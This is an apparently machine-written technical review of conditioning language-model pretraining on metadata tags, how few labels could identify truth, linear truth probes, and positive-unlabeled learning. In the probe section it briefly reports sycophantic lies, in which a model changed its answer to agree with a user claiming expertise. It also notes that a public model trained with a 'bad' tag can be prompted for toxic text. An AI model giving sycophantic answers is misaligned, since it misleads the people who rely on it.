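Tags that record only the source of a text can speed up learning. Gao and colleagues tagged text with its web address for the first nine-tenths of training and used untagged text for the last tenth. Their model, trained on 160 billion tokens, matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. They found gains at every model size they tried, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and on three datasets.

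Addresses also steered toxicity. When the researchers prompted the tagged model with only Wikipedia's address, its text was several times less toxic than that of an ordinary model given no address. The address also made the ordinary model less toxic, though by a smaller amount, presumably because that model had seen Wikipedia's address in web text and learned what kind of writing goes with it. Some steering is therefore possible without tagging, and the tags' contribution is the difference between the two models when both are given the address.

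A value label is more like a quality score than a web address, and the evidence for tagging with quality scores is weaker. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues compared tagging text with its web address to tagging it with a three-level score for educational quality. On tests that gave the model five worked examples first, training with addresses averaged 47.8, ordinary training 46.7 and training with quality scores 46.6. Combining the two tags did worse than using either alone, at 46.1. Asking the quality-tagged model for the top score raised its average from 46.6 to 47.0, barely above ordinary training.

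They also asked the models to continue 100 prompts about health and history, and had GPT-4o grade the results from 1 to 10. On history, the quality-tagged model scored 5.4 without a tag, 5.7 with the top-score tag in front, and 6.5 when guidance exaggerated the tag's effect. But the ordinary model rose from 5.5 to 7.0 with the same tag and guidance. It had never seen a quality tag in training, so the plain meaning of "Quality Score: 5" seems to have been enough to raise its score. On health, the tagged model did better under guidance, scoring 8.7 to the ordinary model's 8.1.

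Tags for topic and format steered more reliably. With guidance, they raised the tagged model's grade from 8.0 to 9.1 on health and from 5.4 to 7.2 on history, well ahead of the ordinary model on both. Steering can also produce text that fits the tags but is false. With strong guidance and the tags for a personal blog on fashion and beauty, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup".

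The three-level score was probably too coarse. The two-digit score in *Beyond URLs* sped up training about as much as addresses did, with final averages of 47.3 and 47.7 over three training runs. Fan and colleagues similarly found that open-ended topic descriptions helped, while a fixed set of topic categories did not. However, a model trained with both addresses and fine scores learned faster at first but ended up no better than an ordinary one.

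These studies provide little evidence about separating good text from bad, because their dataset contained only documents that the classifier had scored at least 3 out of 5. Within that range, "high quality" means very educational rather than fairly educational. A tag that separated careful writing from junk would mark a larger difference in quality.

The speed-up itself is not fully settled either. Fan and colleagues tried the method that leaves the last tenth of training untagged, and on their tests it did no better than ordinary training. They suggest that differences in data, models and test software may explain why they could not reproduce the gain. Most of the gains here are about one point, and many come from single runs.

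### What happens without a tag

Dense tagging can make a model perform worse when its input has no tag. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* demonstrates this most clearly, using artificial grammars that let the experimenters control exactly what a tag revealed.

The experimenters generated each text with five levels of rules and chose one of two rule sets at each level, which gave 32 possible grammars. A tag could reveal none of the five choices, the first, the first three or all five. Half of the training texts carried the tag. The experimenters then gave each model the opening of a text, with no tag, and checked whether it could finish the text grammatically.

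| Choices revealed by the tag in training | 5-token opening | 10-token opening | 25-token opening | 50-token opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

The models trained on detailed tags failed almost completely when given a five-token opening. Tests of their internal activations showed that this was because they could identify the hidden grammar no better than chance after five tokens, while the model trained without tags could often identify it. The models trained on detailed tags caught up when given more text. Average prediction loss without tags was about the same for all four models, presumably because the damage was limited to the first few tokens of each text.

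If the models came to rely on the tag, only the untagged half of the data trained them to identify the grammar. Worryingly, that half was not enough to prevent the problem.

A simple value tag should be much less harmful than a detailed one. The tag that revealed one choice out of five carried a single bit, as a balanced good-or-bad tag does, and it caused no measurable damage. Web addresses are far more detailed, which fits the sharp drop that Gao and colleagues saw when a model trained with addresses throughout was then used without them.

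Tagging also helped less with short prompts in real language. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the model trained with URLs scored about a point higher than the ordinarily trained model when tests included five worked examples. Without examples, the two were practically tied, at 46.9 and 46.7. People often ask short questions, so benchmarks with worked examples may overstate tagging's effect on default behavior.

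None of this shows whether tagging makes a model's default output cleaner. For their headline scores, Korbak and colleagues measured only what their conditional models wrote after a "good" tag. They left tags off some sentences at random, so an ideal model given no tag would write like the whole corpus and be about as toxic as an ordinary model.

Maini and colleagues' scheme should do better in this respect because it tags only harmful text. Their classifiers rated the untagged passages safe, so an ideal network with no tag in its context writes like safe text. This depends on dense tagging. Suppose 10% of a corpus is harmful. If labelers find and tag all of it, none remains in the untagged text. If they tag only a tenth of it, which is 1% of the corpus, the harmful share of the untagged text falls from 10% to 9.1%, and default behavior hardly changes.

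### Learning from bad text without imitating it

Advocates of tagging point to weaknesses in the alternatives. Filters on a finished model's output miss a lot of bad text. Fine-tuning has to remove habits the model has already formed, and Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that large models are quite resistant to forgetting their training data, and that this resistance increases with size. Removing bad text before training wastes data and leaves the model without experience of such text. With tags, the model can learn facts, language and the nature of bad text from the whole corpus, and still generate only good text.

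Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats a pretrained model as a Bayesian prior over texts. Making the model behave well then means conditioning that prior on evidence about what people prefer. Conditional pretraining learns the conditional distribution directly, while fine-tuning approximates it afterward. On this view, bad text is a legitimate part of the prior and doesn't need to be removed.

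The experiments partly support the claim that models benefit from seeing bad text. When Maini and colleagues trained a model only on text with the lowest harm score, it complied with 43.8% of harmful requests after the math fine-tuning, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on everything. They attribute this to the first model never having learned how to respond to harmful patterns. The safe-only model in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* was likewise the least safe under ordinary decoding. But neither comparison isolates the effect of tagging, because the first used no tags and the better models in the second also trained on refusals and rewritten text.

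Unlike filtering, tagging has the side effect of teaching a model to write toxic text after "bad" as well as clean text after "good". Anyone who can control the model's input and decoding can then use the "bad" tag to get toxic text. The developer of a hosted model can block the tag, as Korbak and colleagues did, but no one can enforce that block once the weights are public.

A more basic worry is that the same program often both tagged the training text and graded the results. If the toxicity classifier misses polite contempt, a contemptuous sentence gets a "good" tag in training, and similar sentences get a good score when the model writes them. The thirteenfold drop in toxicity therefore covers only what one classifier detects. This matters less for Python style, where the checker applies the written rules that define good style, and more for privacy, where the detector flagged harmless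 place names.

Other results avoid this problem at least in part. Gao and colleagues graded their models with the same toxicity classifier, but their tags were web addresses, which did not depend on it, and toxicity still fell. The safety experiments of 2025 and 2026 tested models on harmful requests from standard benchmarks instead of reusing the classifier that had assigned the tags. The results for quality scores are discouraging. The tags came from a classifier trained on one language model's ratings, a different model graded the output, and the value tag had no consistent advantage over asking an untagged model for quality. This is why classifier errors matter even when every document has a tag.

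The experiments were also small. Those from 2023 used about a ten-thousandth as much training data as DeepSeek-V4, and the largest model in any of these studies had 8 billion parameters. Larger models may benefit more from tags because they are better at reading context, or less if they can already infer the kind of text from a few words. Gao and colleagues found bigger gains above a billion parameters than at 600 million, which slightly favors the first possibility, but they describe the trend as noisy.

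These tags record harm, style, source or quality, but not truth. One of the ten tests that Gao and colleagues used, TruthfulQA, measures how often a model repeats common falsehoods. Their address-trained model, tested without a tag, scored 38.5, against 35.2 for ordinary training. But an ordinary model trained on 50% more data scored 37.8, as did another trained on better-selected data. The tags seem to have made the model slightly better at most things, and truthfulness may have improved only for that reason.

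## How few labels are enough if the model already sorts text the right way?

Fifty labels could be enough if a model has already sorted statements into a true group and a false group and only has to learn which is which. This is the best case for semi-supervised learning, in which a program learns from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. If the structure of the unlabeled data doesn't line up with the labels, the unlabeled data add little and can even mislead the program.

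Language models probably already sort text by harm and style, which usually show in the wording. It is much less certain that they sort it by truth, and researchers have recently begun to test this by looking inside the models.

### Naming two groups

Castelli and Cover analyzed the favorable case in papers from 1995 and 1996. They assumed that two classes each have their own distribution, and that a learner can recover both distributions from unlabeled data. The learner then needs labels only to find out which distribution belongs to which class, and its chance of matching them wrongly falls exponentially with the number of labels.

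Suppose, then, that a model has divided statements perfectly into two groups. Labelers check 50 statements picked at random, and each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. Each label is a vote for one of the two ways of naming the groups, so the model gets the names wrong only if at least half of the votes are wrong. With n for the number of labels and η for the chance that a label is wrong, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality gives

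Pr(wrong names) ≤ exp(−2n(½ − η)²) = exp(−2 · 50 · 0.3²) = exp(−9) ≈ 0.0001

The exact probability is even lower, at about two in a million. The amount of text does not appear in the formula, so the same 50 labels would do for a thousand statements or a trillion. (The calculation fails if the labelers' mistakes tend to coincide.)

### Covering a thousand groups

Now suppose that the model has sorted its text into 1,000 equally common groups, and that some are true and others false in no particular pattern. A label in one group says nothing about the other 999, so each group needs at least one label of its own. Labelers who pick texts at random will often land in groups they have already labeled. For k equal groups, the average number of labels they need before every group has one is

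k · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) ≈ k · (ln k + 0.58)

With 1,000 groups, it takes about 7,500 random labels to reach every group. The first 3,000 reach 95% of the groups, and the other 4,500 or so are needed to reach the rest. Labelers who could see the groups would need only 1,000 labels, one for each.

Wrong labels do more harm here than in the two-group case, because votes can't be pooled across the whole corpus. If a fifth of the labels are wrong and each group has one label, about 200 of the 1,000 groups will get the wrong name. A majority vote of 13 labels per group, or 13,000 in total, would bring the share of misnamed groups below 1%.

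The number of groups therefore matters far more than the amount of text. Labels on a random 1% of the documents in a ten-trillion-token corpus could cover about 6 million groups of equal size. But real groups vary greatly in size, and a topic with only ten documents in the corpus would have about a 10% chance of getting even one label.

### Many ways to sort the same text

Balcan and Blum (2009), in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, argue that Castelli and Cover's assumption is too strong for most real problems because it leaves only one natural distinction to make. A model could sort the same documents by language, topic, politeness, age or truth, and the unlabeled text doesn't reveal which of these the labelers have in mind.

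Their own framework adds an assumption about the right rule. A compatibility score χ(h, x), between 0 and 1, measures how well each candidate rule h fits that assumption on each example x. If the assumption is that classes form clusters, for example, a rule that cuts through the middle of a cluster gets a low score. The scores don't depend on labels, so a learner can estimate each rule's average score from unlabeled data and discard the rules with low averages. This helps only if the right rule scores well and most others don't. If the data form no clusters, every rule gets the same score and the learner can't discard any.

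The labels then have to decide among the rules that are left. If N rules remain and one of them is perfect, a standard result says that

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

correct labels are enough to find a rule with an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error rate of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, that is about 140 labels for ten rules and 370 for a million. Naming 1,000 groups independently allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, and the formula then gives about 14,000. So it costs little to pick truth out of a long list of candidate distinctions, provided that truth is on the list.

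Without such expectations about the labels, unlabeled data may help very little. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál considered a learner that knows the unlabeled distribution perfectly. For simple rules on a number line, such as "everything above this value is positive", they proved that this knowledge reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as two, when the distribution is smooth. They conjectured that the same holds for every kind of rule, but Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, later found that the saving can be much larger for very rich families of rules.

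Assuming that classes form separate clusters can also lead a learner to the wrong boundary. In one of Ben-David and colleagues' examples, the two classes form bell curves of equal width that overlap so much that their sum has a single peak. The best boundary runs through that peak, but a learner looking for a gap between clusters would never put it there. In another example, the curves have different widths and there is a gap, but a learner that cuts there makes nearly a quarter more errors than it would with the best boundary.

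Ben-David and colleagues show that even when clusters match labels, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of clusters, as in the example with 1,000 groups. Unlabeled data can then reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of about d, the number of dimensions in the data. That could still be a large reduction for a language model, whose internal description of a text has thousands of dimensions.

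### Letting labels spread to their neighbors

Deep networks can sometimes become more accurate than the model-generated labels they train on. In self-training, a first classifier learns from the labeled examples and guesses labels for the unlabeled ones. A second classifier then trains on those guesses, called pseudolabels. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a version in which the second classifier also has to give neighboring examples the same answer. Two photographs are neighbors if small alterations, such as cropping, can make them nearly identical.

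Their theorem requires two things of the data. One is separation, which means that neighbors almost always belong to the same class, with exceptions for only a small fraction μ of examples. The other is expansion. Write Pᵢ(V) for the share of class i that lies in a set V, and N(V) for the set together with its neighbors. Expansion means that every small set V satisfies

Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ c · Pᵢ(V)

for some c greater than 1, up to the size of the whole class. No part of a class is then cut off from the rest. A patch of wrong pseudolabels has a larger surrounding area of correct ones, and a classifier that has to agree with its neighbors will tend to correct the patch. If fewer than a third of the pseudolabels are wrong in every class and c is above 3, the second classifier's error rate is at most

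(2 / (c − 1)) · (error rate of the pseudolabels) + (2c / (c − 1)) · μ

For example, if 10% of the pseudolabels in each class are wrong, c is 9 and μ is 1%, the bound is 2.5% + 2.25%, or 4.75%. Wei and colleagues also proved that with suitable expansion and separation, a learner can find the classes without labels, but not their names, which a few labels would supply.

Whether this works for truth depends on which statements count as neighbors. If neighbors are sentences with similar wording, separation fails badly, because the true sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is one word away from the false "Sydney is the capital of Australia". If neighbors are paraphrases, separation holds but expansion fails, because no chain of paraphrases leads from a sentence about Canberra to one about enzymes. Each fact would then form its own group and need its own label.

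A truth label can therefore spread from one subject to another only if the model represents true statements on different subjects similarly. Wei and colleagues tested their expansion assumption on images, where it is easier to satisfy. They also require neighboring examples to get the same label, which ordinary pretraining does not, so their theorem is at best a guide to what a language model might do.

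### Which way the causes run

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) proposed another test of whether unlabeled data will help. It assumes that the process turning a cause into its effect is independent of how common each cause is. If the features of an example cause its label, the distribution of the features then gives no information about the labels, so unlabeled data don't help. Unlabeled data may help if the label causes the features, as in handwriting, where the intention to write a 7 produces the shape on the page.

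They checked this against others' published experiments. In the seven regression problems where they judged that the target caused some of the features, unlabeled data reduced the error every time (p = 0.0156, the lowest value possible with seven problems). In the nine where they judged that the features caused the target, it usually helped little (p = 0.65). Both sets of problems are small, and the researchers relied on their own judgment to classify them. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) describes learning in the favorable direction as possible only in principle.

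For harm, the causal direction seems favorable, because a writer's hostility shapes the words. Whether the same holds for truth depends on how much the facts shape what people write about them.

### A toy corpus in which truth emerges without labels

Researchers usually test whether a model separates true from false statements by training a probe on its activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and classifies the statement by whether the sum exceeds a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. If one direction separates true statements from false ones, the model must encode something correlated with truth. But the probe learns from labels, so its success doesn't show that truth would stand out without them.

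*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such a direction forms because false statements tend to occur together, so recognizing one helps a model predict the next. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat.

They looked for this pattern in about 71,000 mentions of events in news articles, where annotators had marked each event as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% were false. Two mentions from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, twice as often as expected by chance. This supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because the annotations record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate sentence that denies a rumor contains an event marked false.

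The main experiment used an artificial corpus in which every training sequence had four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. In 99% of sequences both attributes were correct for their subjects, and in the rest both were random. Nothing else distinguished true sequences from false ones, so the model could not rely on style.

A one-layer model memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches. At that stage it predicted the correct attribute even after a false one. A linear truth direction appeared suddenly, but only at around 7,500 batches, after about a million examples. The model then began to lower its confidence in the second attribute whenever the first was wrong.

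The researchers could also see that the model does this by retrieving the right attribute for the first subject and comparing it with the one in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel out, and a later step that rescales the activations makes the next prediction more confident.

When 99% of sequences were true, knowing whether a sequence was true saved only 0.08 bits on average, but the model still learned to use that information. The direction appeared even when 99.9% were true. These results are encouraging for sparse tagging, but the model had almost nothing else to learn, whereas a large language model has many more useful things competing for its capacity.

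Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same sequence of events in small models trained on English sentences about real facts. They trained on one kind of fact at a time, such as where people work, and did not test whether the direction carries over from one kind to another. They also tested Llama 3 8B, an ordinary pretrained model, on sentences about the languages people speak. The correct answer in a third sentence was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Pushing the activations along the model's truth direction made the correct answer more probable again.

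In all of these experiments, "true" means the attribute that appears most often with a subject in the training data. If most writers are wrong about something, a direction formed this way would classify their mistake as true.

### Errors that follow a rule

Random errors are the easy case because no pattern connects them. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested what happens when errors are consistent with one another. He started from the idea that training rewards short descriptions of the data. One set of rules covers all the correct answers, but a model has to memorize random mistakes one by one, so it might come to prefer the truth simply because the truth takes less to store. A consistent false theory is just as compact, so the model should not have this reason to prefer the truth over it.

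He trained models from scratch on 5,000 math problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version of the corpus the mistakes were random. In another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. He then measured how much probability the model gave the correct solution compared with every mistake that the error generator could have made:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible mistake))

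A model that only copies the frequencies in its training data scores exactly 50%. The usual test is misleading because it compares the correct solution with one mistake at a time. If there are 12 possible mistakes, such a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each mistake about 4%, so the correct solution wins every comparison even though the model has no preference for it.

With random mistakes, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in the 86-million-parameter model, where the usual test would have given 87%. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution. With a consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, and it came close to 50% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Results were similar in models of up to 3 billion parameters. At the largest size, the share was 56.6% with random mistakes and 49.3% with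 consistent ones.

The results did not support the compression explanation. When Krestnikov made a false rule longer, so that it took more to store, the share of the correct solution did not rise. Whether the model could predict the mistake seemed to matter more. In one corpus, a digit in the problem determined which mistake appeared, and the share fell to about 43%, although the correct solution still beat that mistake. The correct solution did beat one simple false rule, with a share of 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

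Outside mathematics, false claims often form consistent systems. Astrology and homeopathy have textbooks, technical terms and claims that support one another. A model trained on unlabeled text may well group the claims of each system together, but nothing in the text marks the group as false. Labels would have to mark each system separately, unless the model detects something the systems share.

### How general is the truth direction?

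Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether the same direction works for different kinds of truth. They collected statements that were true or false by definition, as facts about the world, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as ethical judgments. They trained probes on one kind of statement and tested them on the others, mainly in the chat model Llama 3.3 70B. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

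Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on, and they transferred well to the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. They did equally badly on a test in which the prompt told the model to be dishonest, but that result is weaker evidence about truth because the test counted true statements as lies.

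A probe trained on all the kinds of truth together did well on each one, so a general direction exists. A probe trained on a single kind may miss it. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain directions ranging from general ones to ones that work for only one kind of truth.

The general direction is less useful for tagging than it sounds, for two reasons. First, it has to classify "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, which suggests that it tracks agreement with an accepted source more than agreement with the world. Second, when the researchers steered the model by pushing activations along a direction specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers of that kind, but pushing along the general direction made the model slightly worse. A probe can therefore detect a property that the model hardly uses when it writes.

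Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, question whether true and false are the right pair of categories. They tested 16 models, with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters each, on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Some of the statements, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", used invented names that the models could not have learned anything about.

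Ordinary probes often classified these statements confidently as true or false, and transferred poorly among the three subjects. A probe with a third category, "neither", did better on both counts. The directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. They scored 1.93 on a measure that equals 1 if two directions lie on a single line and 2 if they are at right angles.

The tests differ a good deal, which may explain why the poor transfer seems to contradict Ying and colleagues. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used smaller models and scored probes on all three categories, which penalizes a probe that can distinguish only two. Both studies find that a probe can learn something narrower than truth when its training examples are all of one kind. The same could happen to a model pretrained on labels that are all of one kind.

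### True or merely plausible?

Plausibility is probably the hardest property to separate from truth, because most plausible statements are true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test that separates the two. The prompt contains labeled statements that are obviously true or obviously false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then has to label common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there.

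A model that treats the labels as "sounds true" and "sounds false" mislabels statements that sound true but are false, or sound false but are true. Wen and colleagues tested versions of the OLMo 3 models saved at many points during pretraining on such statements. The models switched back and forth between judging by truth and by plausibility, even late in training, so their performance did not improve steadily.

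Such switches can be extreme. In another of their tests, the example sums in the prompt have the answers 1, 2 and 3, and the model has to solve the next sum instead of continuing the series. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on common benchmarks were stable throughout. Averaging the weights of five saved versions reduced the swings but did not remove them.

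The labels in these tests were in the prompt, not the training data, so a model trained on tags might behave differently. But the same ambiguity would remain. If every tagged statement is obvious, "true" and "plausible" fit the tags equally well, and adding another million obvious statements would not tell them apart. The switching also suggests that the model contains both ways of sorting, and that small differences in recent training data can determine which one it uses.

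### What each answer means for the number of labels

A few hundred labels would identify truth if it were a single clean category in these models. The best evidence that it is one is the general direction that Ying and colleagues found, but finding that direction required training on every kind of statement, and steering along it did not improve answers.

If truth is split into many categories, the number of labels needed depends on how narrow they are. A thousand subjects, or a thousand bodies of consistent belief, would need about 10,000 labels, which a group of experts could produce in a few months. Labeling becomes impossible only if each category shrinks to a single fact. The transfer across different kinds of truth is evidence against that extreme, at least for facts the model has already learned. Labels on other statements can't supply information the model lacks, as with the invented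 cities.

When truth is entangled with plausibility, the most useful labels are on statements where the two differ. Suppose they agree on 95% of statements. Fifty random statements would then include only two or three where they differ, and 8% of the time would include none. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, reaching the same assurance as in the two-group example takes 50 labels on statements where truth and plausibility differ, or about 1,000 labels on random statements. Experts who look for surprising truths and popular errors could manage with 50, though these are also the statements they are most likely to get wrong.

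The evidence best fits the view that models have a partly shared representation of truth, which includes many narrower ones and overlaps heavily with what sounds right. A reasonable guess is that thousands of well-chosen labels could identify the intended category if they covered many subjects and included plenty of surprising cases.

That estimate assumes a learner that searches for a rule to fit all of its labels. Pretraining instead adjusts the network slightly for each document, and a tag does little to lower the loss. A few thousand tagged documents among ten billion might be enough to define truth but far too few to teach the network what the tag means.

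## What can a model conclude from text that has no label?

When labels are sparse, a missing label is almost no evidence of a text's quality, because nobody has checked most of the corpus. Suppose that 40% of a corpus of a million documents is reliable, and that labelers tag 1% of the reliable documents, or 4,000, as "good". Of the 996,000 untagged documents, 396,000 (39.8%) are reliable, so a model that treats every untagged document as bad is wrong about two in five of them.

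A model can learn a lot by comparing the tagged documents with the rest, as long as labelers chose which documents to tag at random from the reliable ones. Research on positive-unlabeled learning establishes what such a comparison can and cannot show.

### Lists with no opposite

Ordinary classifiers learn from both positive and negative examples, but many records contain only positive ones. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) describes a database of over 4,000 proteins that take part in signaling across cell membranes. There is no list of proteins that don't belong in it. A biologist could only offer "all other proteins" as negative examples, and some of those belong in the database but haven't been added yet.

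Collections of trustworthy text have the same gap. A list of recommended textbooks doesn't come with a list of the books its compilers read and rejected. Treating everything off the list as bad is called the closed-world assumption. Bekker and Davis explain that it is popular because it lets people use standard methods for fully labeled data.

### The random-draw assumption

Elkan and Noto assume that labelers never tag an unreliable text, and that every reliable text has the same chance c of getting a tag, whatever its subject, style or source. In the notation used so far, the labeling propensity e(x) equals c for every reliable text. It follows that

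p(s=1 | x) = p(y=1 | x) · p(s=1 | y=1, x) = c · p(y=1 | x)

The first step holds because only reliable texts get tags, and the second is the random-draw assumption.

In the example, c is 0.01. Suppose that a classifier trained to separate tagged from untagged documents gives an article a 0.009 chance of having a tag. Dividing by c gives p(y=1 | x) = 0.9, so the article is 90% likely to be reliable. If it turns out to have no tag, Elkan and Noto's formula for unlabeled examples lowers that figure only slightly:

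p(y=1 | x, s=0) = [(1 − c) / c] · [0.009 / (1 − 0.009)] = 0.899

So under these assumptions, the missing tag reduces the article's chance of being reliable from 90% to 89.9%.

The tag probabilities also rank documents correctly by reliability, even if c is unknown. But a correct classifier never gives a document more than a 1% chance of having a tag, so the usual cutoff of 50% would reject every document. The equivalent cutoff here is 0.5%.

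A language model trained with tags at the end of documents learns to predict p(s=1 | x). Even after a flawless text, it should give the "good" tag a probability of at most 1%. Developers who use the tag to choose among drafts should therefore compare the drafts' tag probabilities rather than wait for a draft that the model would probably tag.

Elkan and Noto tried the method on 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, with a fifth of the positives labeled. They estimated c, the fraction of positives that are labeled, at 0.193 from 20 held-out labeled points, close to the true 0.2. The resulting classifier agreed closely with one trained on all the labels wherever positive and negative points were both common.

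Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to do this kind of inference. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, trained one on artificial tables in which only some of the positive rows had labels. Given a new table, it estimated the class of every unlabeled row in one pass and was more accurate on average than four standard methods across 20 benchmarks. But it had trained on exactly this task. Ordinary pretraining trains a model to predict text, so there is less reason to expect the same skill from an ordinary language model.

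### Why the base rate stays hidden

To convert the probability that a text is tagged into the probability that it is reliable, developers need to know c, the share of reliable text that labelers tagged. Counting the tags gives them only the product c · π = 0.004, where π is the share of the corpus that is reliable. Perhaps 40% of the corpus is reliable and labelers tagged 1% of that portion, or perhaps 20% is reliable and they tagged 2% of it. An article with a tag probability of 0.009 is 90% likely to be reliable in the first case but only 45% likely in the second.

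More text cannot settle the matter. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, show this by splitting the same corpus in two ways. Write p₊ for the distribution of reliable text and p₋ for that of unreliable text. Then for any γ between 0 and π,

p(x) = π · p₊(x) + (1 − π) · p₋(x) = (π − γ) · p₊(x) + (1 − π + γ) · p₋′(x)

where p₋′ is a mixture of p₋ and some of p₊. With γ = 0.2, the second version moves 200,000 documents that look exactly like reliable ones into the unreliable group. Both versions predict the same tagged documents and the same untagged ones, so no test on the corpus can tell them apart.

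The data set an upper limit on the base rate, as *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) explains. Researchers commonly assume that the base rate equals this limit, which makes the two groups as different as possible. This assumption is correct only if the unreliable text is not itself a mixture that contains p₊, a condition called irreducibility.

Garg and colleagues make a stronger assumption that is easier to use. They train a classifier to separate positive from unlabeled examples and look for a score above which nearly every example is positive. Suppose 10% of the tagged documents and 4% of all documents score above some level. If every document above that level is reliable, the base rate is 4/10, or 40%. If unreliable documents also score that high and make up a tenth of the group, the group grows to 4.44% of all documents and the estimate rises to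 44%, although the true base rate is still 40%.

Elkan and Noto's own estimate of c has the same weakness. They average the classifier's output over held-out labeled examples, which works if each example is certain to be positive given its features. If the features of each reliable document make it only 90% likely to be reliable, the average is 0.009 instead of 0.01, and the estimated base rate is again 44%.

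Truth is a hard case for all of these methods. A skillful fabrication can read exactly like an accurate report, so a classifier may not find a large group of documents that are all true. Machine-checked proofs might be such a group, but labelers would surely tag proofs more often than other true text, which would violate the random-draw assumption.

Measuring the base rate would be simpler. If experts checked 400 documents drawn at random from the whole corpus, their estimate would usually be within five percentage points of the true 40%. This assumes they can reach a verdict on every document, including the obscure ones.

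### Measuring errors without bad examples

Developers may want to train a classifier to tag the rest of the corpus before pretraining. To do this, they need to estimate how often the classifier is wrong, even though they have no examples of unreliable text.

Write ℓ₊ for the loss on a text if the right answer is "reliable" and ℓ₋ for the loss if the right answer is "unreliable". The quantity to minimize is called the risk:

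risk = π · avg₊[ℓ₊] + (1 − π) · avg₋[ℓ₋]

Here avg₊ is an average over reliable text and avg₋ an average over unreliable text. Nobody can compute avg₋ directly, but the corpus as a whole is a mixture of the two, so subtraction gives

(1 − π) · avg₋[ℓ₋] = avg_all[ℓ₋] − π · avg₊[ℓ₋]

Substituting this into the risk gives the unbiased risk estimator:

risk = π · avg₊[ℓ₊] + { avg_all[ℓ₋] − π · avg₊[ℓ₋] }

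Suppose that 40% of the documents in a corpus are reliable and that some of these are tagged. A classifier accepts 39% of all documents and 90% of the tagged ones. If the tagged documents are a random sample of the reliable ones, the classifier accepts 90% of all reliable documents, or 36% of the corpus. The other 3% that it accepts must be unreliable. It also wrongly rejects 10% of the reliable documents, or 4% of the corpus, so its error rate is 7%. This calculation requires the share of documents that are reliable, but no examples of unreliable ones.

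The estimator fails badly when a classifier can memorize its training data. A classifier that accepts only the 4,000 tagged documents makes no mistakes on them, so the first term is zero and the part in braces is 0.004 − 0.4. The estimated error rate is about −40%, but on new documents the classifier would reject everything and be wrong 40% of the time.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, point out that the part in braces stands for an average loss and so can't really be negative. Their correction replaces it with zero whenever it falls below zero:

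risk = π · avg₊[ℓ₊] + max{ 0, avg_all[ℓ₋] − π · avg₊[ℓ₋] }

When a batch of training examples pushes that part too far below zero, the algorithm steps in the opposite direction, which undoes some of the memorizing.

They tested the correction on telling even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. With the unbiased estimator, the training risk went negative and the network did poorly on new digits. With the correction, the network ended with the lowest risk on new digits, lower even than that of a network trained on 100 labeled even digits and 50 labeled odd ones.

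The formulas treat the unlabeled pool as a sample of the whole corpus, but the tagged documents have usually been taken out of it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, show that developers can fix this by putting the labeled examples back into the pool when they compute avg_all. On one image task, the fix raised the unbiased estimator's accuracy from 80.2% to 85.9%. When few documents are tagged, removing them causes little error, since the pool is 39.8% reliable instead of 40%.

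Wang and colleagues compared 17 algorithms and found that none was best on every dataset and measure, though some of the early, simple ones did well. Wang and colleagues also criticize the common practice of using negative examples to choose an algorithm's settings, since by definition these examples aren't available.

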